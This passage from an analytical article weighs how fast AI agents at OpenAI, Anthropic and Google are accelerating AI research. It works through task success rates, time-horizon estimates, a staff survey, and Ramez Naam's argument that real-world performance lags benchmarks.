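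According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI itself warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 75% on routine tasks and 10% on hard ones. If routine tasks make up 20% of requests in March and 55% in October, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46% even though the agents haven't improved.

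There is some reason to suspect such a shift. Between January and August, researchers used agents more for every kind of work, and OpenAI noted particular increases in technical help and monitoring, the two tasks with the highest success rates. But OpenAI measured that change in tokens, across tasks of all lengths, so the data don't show how the mix changed among two-to-four-hour tasks. Researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level work, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the progress. OpenAI could settle this by testing its March and October agents on the same random sample of past requests.

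The agents still do only part of the work. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the November report, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety still credited people with all the ideas they named.

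Spending has risen much faster than success. At public prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, up 62% in a month. Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. This shows that researchers find agents useful enough to run constantly, though the company pays and may have plenty of spare computing power.

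A survey of 101 research staff gives a better idea of how useful the agents are. OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A team that loses 40% of its people and gets the same amount done must be $1/0.6\approx1.7$ times as productive per person. With Greenblatt's weights, the earlier formula for research labour and computing power converts an uplift of 1.7 into overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. This happens to match the ratio between OpenAI's index and Epoch AI's.

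By the same reasoning, the 12-fold uplift that some Anthropic staff reported would justify giving up 92% of one's colleagues. The OpenAI answers are hypothetical and may be too low, because people may dislike the thought of losing colleagues or may have assumed they could fall back on older agents. But asking people about a trade, unlike asking about their own productivity, makes them weigh AI against something they know well.

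### Naam's argument from real work

Ramez Naam, who had placed Mythos Preview on the industry trend in April, argued in September that runaway self-improvement was not imminent. In November he used the new company data to make a stronger claim in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He calculated the longest real research task an agent can complete 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google.

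Google DeepMind published its figures with the release of Gemini 4 Argon, in a chart much like OpenAI's. The chart covers a single period, so it shows how long Google's tasks are but not how fast that length is growing.

Naam compared both numbers with predictions from benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubles with about every five ECI points, so a model's index score can be used to estimate its horizon. Those estimates were 33 times the real figure at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Naam also found the gap was widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work had grown much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

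Part of the difference arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and someone who knows the project can be up to ten times faster, a problem that Naam acknowledges. With the full tenfold correction, the remaining gaps are about 3-fold and 4-fold, or roughly two doublings. At 14 ECI points a year, that is seven to nine months of progress. Naam's benchmark figures are also estimates. The 33-fold gap at OpenAI implies a benchmark horizon of almost 9 hours, more than twice the 4 hours that Naam gives for Mythos Preview on METR's chart. A five-point error in the index score would double or halve the 9-hour figure.

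If the gap between benchmarks and real work stayed constant, performance on real work would improve as fast as on the benchmarks, however large the gap. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would trail by less than two years. Naam makes a similar point, noting that even a 100-fold gap is only seven doublings. His case against a fast take-off therefore depends on the gap getting wider.

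OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check on that. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two task lengths, with each group placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 80% success, growth is very slow, as Naam says. At 50%, the same data show a doubling every five months, not much slower than the roughly four months that 14 ECI points a year would imply. The two rows differ because success rose more on long tasks than on short ones, so the curve flattened and its high-success end barely moved.

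The 80% row is also less certain. Both success rates in October were below 50%, so the 80% horizon comes from extending the curve well beyond the data. It is also sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete. If 10% of the requests were impossible, the October horizon rises to 26 minutes and the doubling time falls to nine months. Naam made his own allowance for such requests, and it didn't change his conclusions much. OpenAI's charts include other task lengths, so a fit to all of them would be better. But the claim that real work is falling ever further behind depends heavily on which success rate the analyst chooses.

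The 80% horizon is better evidence about full automation. A lab that wants AI to do research without people needs high reliability, because an error in one task can spoil the next ten. The 50% horizon is better evidence about whether AI is already speeding people up, since a researcher who checks every result can save time with an agent that fails half the time, as long as checking is quick. Naam could therefore be right that a fully automated researcher is far off, and METR could also be right about Anthropic's present pace.

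Other writers have argued both sides. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* used one of Naam's charts to answer a critic who argued from METR's horizons and the ECI that very capable AI was close. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, a scenario of rapid self-improvement, drew the opposite conclusion from recent evidence. Mother Jones quotes him as saying that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all". Naam found that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by more than 100 times, but he credits it with warning that benchmark times and real times could differ greatly.

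### How the companies' figures could fit together

Anthropic has not published success rates by task length, so outsiders can't apply Naam's method to the company that reports the doubling. Its statement that Claude leads 26% of research work isn't a substitute for those rates, because that number is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Naam called on Anthropic to publish data like OpenAI's.

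Several explanations would allow METR's 1.9 and OpenAI's 1.2 both to be correct. They lead to different expectations for 2027:

| Explanation | Scores in 2027 | Everyday work in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gets more out of AI than its rivals do | Claude models pull ahead on the public index by about 13 points a year | Anthropic's agents improve faster than OpenAI's |
| Anthropic was catching up | Its slope falls back towards 14 points a year | Agents at both companies improve at a similar rate |
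| The companies use different tests | Their private indices still disagree, but the public one shows similar slopes | No particular change |
| The fastest progress is in unreleased models | The public frontier rises above its old line as they come out | Staff see gains months before customers do |
| OpenAI's speed-up is too recent to show | Its slope rises well above 16 points a year | Success rates keep climbing on a fixed set of tasks |
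| Only easily graded work has sped up | Indices rise quickly | Reliability and research judgment improve slowly |

Catching up with other companies explains the early part of Anthropic's acceleration better than the later part. Naam thinks it accounts for much of the acceleration. But by his own April conversion, Mythos Preview had already caught up with the industry, and METR's ratio rose when METR added models that Anthropic finished between July and October. A company that was only catching up should have slowed down by then. The scores for those later models come from Anthropic's private index, so outsiders can't check whether the newest models are ahead of OpenAI's.

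Delayed releases could reconcile Anthropic's figures with the public trend, but only if the delay is long. With a six-month delay, a doubling in October 2025 would reach the public in April 2026 and put the public frontier about 6 points above its trend line by September, which Epoch AI would probably have noticed. With a nine-month delay, the gap would be only about 2 points, which is easy to miss. The delay for Anthropic's most capable models may be about nine months, since the company was still selling Mythos 5.1 only to vetted organisations in the autumn.

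Higher spending could also have driven Anthropic's pace. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. They did not determine how much AI had contributed. Their finding is compatible with METR's on training compute, because inputs also include staff and experiments. If the economists are right, Anthropic's progress in 2027 should track its budget and slow if spending stops accelerating, however good its agents become.

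The idea that only easily graded work has sped up fits the widest range of evidence, including Epoch AI's earlier result on tasks with tight limits, METR's finding that models design poor evaluations, and the low success rates of OpenAI's agents on complex code. It can't explain the difference between the two companies by itself, because both build their indices from easily graded tests. Anthropic's index would also have to contain more of the tasks that improved fastest, or Anthropic would have to train harder for them.

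Index scores alone could distinguish some of these cases within a year. At 14 points a year, the public frontier would gain 7 points in the first half of 2027, and at 1.9 times that rate it would gain 13. At 16.4 points a year it would gain only 8, which is too close to the old trend to distinguish from it.

OpenAI's task data would bear more directly on the dispute over real work. If the 50% horizon of OpenAI's agents keeps doubling every five months, they will complete half of twelve-hour research tasks by October 2027. At the slow rate in the table, their 80% horizon would be only about 26 minutes by then.
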